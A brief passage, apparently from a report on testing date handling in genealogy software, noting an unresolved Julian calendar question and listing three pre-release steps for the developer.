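The comparison is exhaustive for 9,999 years, but it can't resolve the question about the Julian calendar. The profile also lists three steps for the developer before release: run the missing tests with a database, import a family tree that contains the date, and ask the site's owners which calendar they want for early records.
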